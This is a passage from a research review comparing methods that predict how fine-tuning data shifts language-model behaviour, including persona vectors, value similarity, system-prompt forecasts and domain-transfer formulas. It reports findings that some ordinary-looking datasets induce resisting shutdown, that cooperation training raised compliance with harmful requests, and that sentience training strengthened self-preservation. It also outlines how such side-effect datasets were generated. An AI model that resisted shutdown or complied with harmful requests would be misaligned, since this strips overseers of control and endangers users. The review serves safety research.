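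Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. To build one, a researcher collects answers that show a trait and answers that show its opposite, then subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first. This gives a candidate direction v for each layer, and the researcher keeps the one that most changes the model's behaviour when added to its activations.

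A dataset's score is then its average projection difference,

ΔP = average of v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′)),

where y is the dataset's answer to prompt x, y′ is the starting model's own answer, and a is the average activation over the answer. Kowal and colleagues' simplest score, described earlier, uses only the first term. The second term removes whatever the prompt itself contributes. A question about poisons may point along an "evil" direction however the model answers it, and the subtraction largely cancels this.

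Generating an answer to every training prompt takes the most compute. *DataShield* (2026) avoids this step by using the activation at the prompt's last token in place of the model's own answer. It projects the difference onto a direction for complying with requests and ranks ordinary instruction data by the result. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples sharply raised the success rate of attacks, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples left the models safe. The ranking is therefore useful at its extremes, but it does not give the developer an expected attack success rate for the whole dataset.

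*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the starting model's representations make emergent misalignment predictable. But in its experiments, paraphrasing prompts or appending random tokens to them changed misalignment in ways that neither a single general misalignment direction nor a simple measure of distance predicted.

### Comparing representations of 66 values

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested several kinds of representation on the same fine-tuned models. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, trained four base models on one value at a time, and measured how each trained model acted in scenarios where two values conflict.

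Their outcome G(v₁, v₂) measures how training on value v₁ changes adherence to value v₂. If adherence rises, G is the rise divided by the largest possible rise. If adherence falls, G is minus the fraction of the original adherence that was lost. For example, if adherence starts at 60%, a rise to 80% gives 0.5 and a fall to 30% gives −0.5.

For each pair of values, the paper compares G with the similarity of the two values' representations. The best methods used activations and reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with G. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05, so two values can have similar descriptions and still have little effect on each other in training.

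One of the five methods used gradients, but not to make a one-step prediction. Liu and colleagues computed how the loss changes with the model's activations, not its weights, and they used a small set of contrasting answers instead of the training data. They used the layer that worked best for persona vectors. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the weight gradients of an actual dataset would do better or worse.

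A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't predict that training on honesty affects caution more than training on caution affects honesty. Liu and colleagues estimate that this limits any such score to a correlation of 0.89 with G, which they get by correlating G with the average of itself and its mirror image. The 0.89 isn't strong evidence that G is symmetric, because the average includes G itself. Even if effects in the two directions were unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.71. A value of 0.89 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.58 between the two directions.

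### System prompts, other models and Claude

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of forecasts. They fine-tuned three models on demonstrations of one trait at a time, such as cooperation or risk-taking, and measured the change in 23 other traits. The table shows how well each forecast ranked these side effects.

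| Forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.21–0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data with no target trait | 0.34 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |
| The opposite effect, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

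The system prompt is the most practical of these. It needs no training, and it did much better than asking Claude to reason about the outcome, even though Claude could read the test questions and scoring rules. Claude's accuracy varied little with the theory it was told to use. But a system prompt works only if the developer can name the trait that the model will learn from the data. For example, a developer who saw only lists of numbers in the data would not know to write a prompt telling the model to love pandas.

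Other forecasts should get credit only for improving on the third row, which predicts the average effect of training. To predict how training on cooperation affects narcissism, for example, it averages the effects on narcissism of training on every other trait. It uses no information about the cooperation data, yet it predicts as well as the system prompt. In Qwen3.5-9B, the change shared across traits closely followed the difference between the model and its base version, which suggests that fine-tuning partly undoes earlier training. Nadaf's gradient forecasts also barely distinguished between training on insecure code and training on educational code.

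That average doesn't capture the side effects specific to a dataset, some of which are worrying. Training on cooperation made all three models comply more often with harmful requests, although Claude had predicted the opposite from correlations between human personality traits. Training the models to claim sentience strengthened self-preservation.

Hunter and colleagues' supervised runs were very short. Each used 50 examples in batches of eight, which came to about seven updates on the Qwen models (one epoch) and 21 on Nemotron-3-Super-120B (three epochs). They ran each combination only once and excluded runs that failed to teach the target trait, but a developer can't identify those runs before training. The correlations may be lower for longer runs or for datasets whose effect on the target trait is unknown.

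### Asking a language model to read the data

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger testbed of 6,575 datasets. Each dataset has about 150 examples and looks ordinary, but induces one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, in Qwen3-1.7B. Of these datasets, 72% also induced the behaviour in all five other models tested. This agrees with Hunter and colleagues' finding that a dataset's effect on one model is a good guide to its effect on another.

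Twenty-one machine-learning researchers looked at 64 of the datasets and tried to choose a behaviour that each one would induce. They were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets induced several behaviours. But 67% of the datasets made the model resist shutdown more often, so always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers. If only the behaviour each dataset was built to induce counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

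GPT-5.6 Sol's seemingly much better result is not directly comparable with Claude's correlation of 0.35, because choosing one behaviour from a list is easier than ranking hundreds of positive and negative effects. Someone also has to know which behaviours to put on the list. When another model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to name four possible side effects without a list, for 19% of the collection none of the four matched the target.

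### Predicting which questions will go wrong

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked why a misaligned model answers some questions much worse than others. They recorded the starting model's activations on each test question, without an answer, and squared their projections onto 150 randomly chosen activations. They then used a linear regression on these squared values to predict each question's alignment score after fine-tuning. The regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fit, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.45 to 0.71.

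The regression uses activations from before fine-tuning, but it is fitted to the scores of a model that has already been fine-tuned. A developer can use it to avoid testing every question, but not to find out whether a new dataset is dangerous. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the pattern of scores can't depend only on the starting model, or every harmful dataset would produce the same one.

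Their results on training settings matter more for forecasting rates. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning rates and schedules. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the final training loss had a correlation of 0.84 with the alignment score, so runs that learned the bad advice better tended to be more misaligned. No schedule produced a clearly safer model at the same loss. A forecast that ignores how well the model will learn its training data therefore omits one of the main causes of the outcome.

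### From the training domain to other domains

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, turn this relationship into a formula for rates. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one domain and measured the same behaviour in others. If p is the rate in the training domain and q is the rate elsewhere, they found that

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

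where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and α and β are constants for that pair of domains. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.5. When half the answers in the training domain are unsafe, the formula predicts 16% elsewhere. At 84% in the training domain it predicts 31%, and at 98% about half.

Changing the learning rate, training time, weight decay or LoRA rank mostly moved models along the same line. The line also transferred fairly well between models. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it on four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B was one exception. After training on advice about extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

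The slope of the line did depend on which layers could change. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. Forecasts based on the starting model's activations are the same whichever layers can change. A one-step prediction can account for the choice by summing over only the weights that will change, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether gradients predict the difference in slope.

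The formula needs the fine-tuned model's rate in the training domain, and earlier runs to fit the line, so it can't forecast from data alone. In a pilot, a developer could still fit the line to several early checkpoints and extend it to the rate expected at the end of training, because training time moves a model along the line. This would work only for behaviour that the training answers show, so it wouldn't help with Ye and colleagues' datasets, where the side effect is absent from the training domain.

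### Choosing a method for each task

The table compares these methods with the gradient forecasts and pilot runs discussed earlier.

| Method | Most useful for | Accounts for optimizer and epochs? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradients | Ranking examples | First step only | Gradients for the data and probes |
| Average activations (*From Data to Behavior*) | Warning about a dataset | No | 10–27% of a LoRA run |
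| Persona projection | Ranking examples, comparing datasets | No | Forward passes, often a new answer per prompt |
| Value similarity | Side effects of a known value | No | Activations on contrasting answers |
| System prompt | Side effects of a known trait | No | Sampling answers |
| Language model as reader | Naming likely side effects | Only through its own reasoning | Reading a sample of the data |
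| Activations on test questions | Finding the worst questions | Through the fine-tuned scores | A completed run |
| In-domain rate | Predicting a rate elsewhere | Yes | A completed run, plus runs to fit the line |
| Same data on another model | Side effects of a dataset | Yes, if the settings match | A run on that model |
| Short fine-tune | Predicting a rate | Yes, for the steps it covers | Part of the planned run |

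Evidence from retraining supports both gradients and persona projections for ranking examples. For comparing datasets, results from other models and from language-model readers are more encouraging than those from gradients at the starting weights. Among methods for predicting rates, only those that involve some training account for how much the model learns.

These judgements are tentative because the studies used different runs. Liu and colleagues compared activations, activation gradients, weight changes and text descriptions, but not system prompts or language-model forecasts. Hunter and colleagues compared system prompts and language-model forecasts, but none of the methods Liu and colleagues did. *From Data to Behavior* compared its method only with keywords, a language-model judge and random activations. None of these studies tested all four of one-step weight gradients, persona projections,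 a language-model reader and a short fine-tune on the same runs. Their correlations don't show which method is best, because 0.45 on one set of outcomes may be harder to reach than 0.58 on another.

### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test would begin with many datasets and a fixed list of probes. Ye and colleagues' collection is a good starting point, but it contains only datasets that raised the target behaviour, so a method that always predicted a rise would score very well. The search also favoured datasets that language models got wrong, which puts language models that forecast by reading the data at a disadvantage.

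The third bias favours gradients, because they were used to make some of the datasets. Ye and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite ordinary answers, and rewarded each example according to how much giving it more weight in a single fine-tuning step would favour answers that show the behaviour. Many of the resulting datasets did change behaviour after real fine-tuning, which is encouraging for one-step scores. But a test of one-step gradients should leave those datasets out or report them separately, and should add ordinary datasets and ones rejected during the search because they had no clear effect.

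The researchers would then train the same model on every dataset with several random seeds, because Ye and colleagues found that some side effects did not reappear on retraining, and no method can predict a difference that is only noise. They would also train for both one and several epochs, with two learning rates, to measure how much accuracy the methods lose because they don't account for these settings.

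Researchers would have to fix every forecast, including the layer, the scaling constant α and any threshold, before anyone saw the results. They should choose these settings using other datasets and other behaviours. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) offers a useful design for methods that learn from past runs. It keeps the predictor and its training procedure the same and changes only the inputs, which are descriptions of the data, signals from early training, or both. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the information in the inputs.

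Researchers should score each task differently. To test a ranking of examples, they should remove the highest-ranked ones and retrain. To compare datasets, they should subtract each probe's average effect across all the datasets before computing a correlation. To test predicted rates, they should report the error in percentage points, next to the error from predicting no change.

The most important baseline is a short fine-tune that uses the same total compute as the forecast. It should follow the first steps of the planned learning-rate schedule, since compressing the schedule would make it a different run. In the panda experiment on Qwen3-14B, the activation forecast took 18% as long as three epochs of tuning, so the matching baseline is about half an epoch of training, minus the time needed to sample answers. *From Data to Behavior* did not test this baseline. A fine-tune of that length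 might have revealed the collapse in the preference for New York, which the paper's forecast missed. But it would not rank the training examples, so gradients and projections could still be worth computing to clean a dataset, even if the short fine-tune predicted every rate better.
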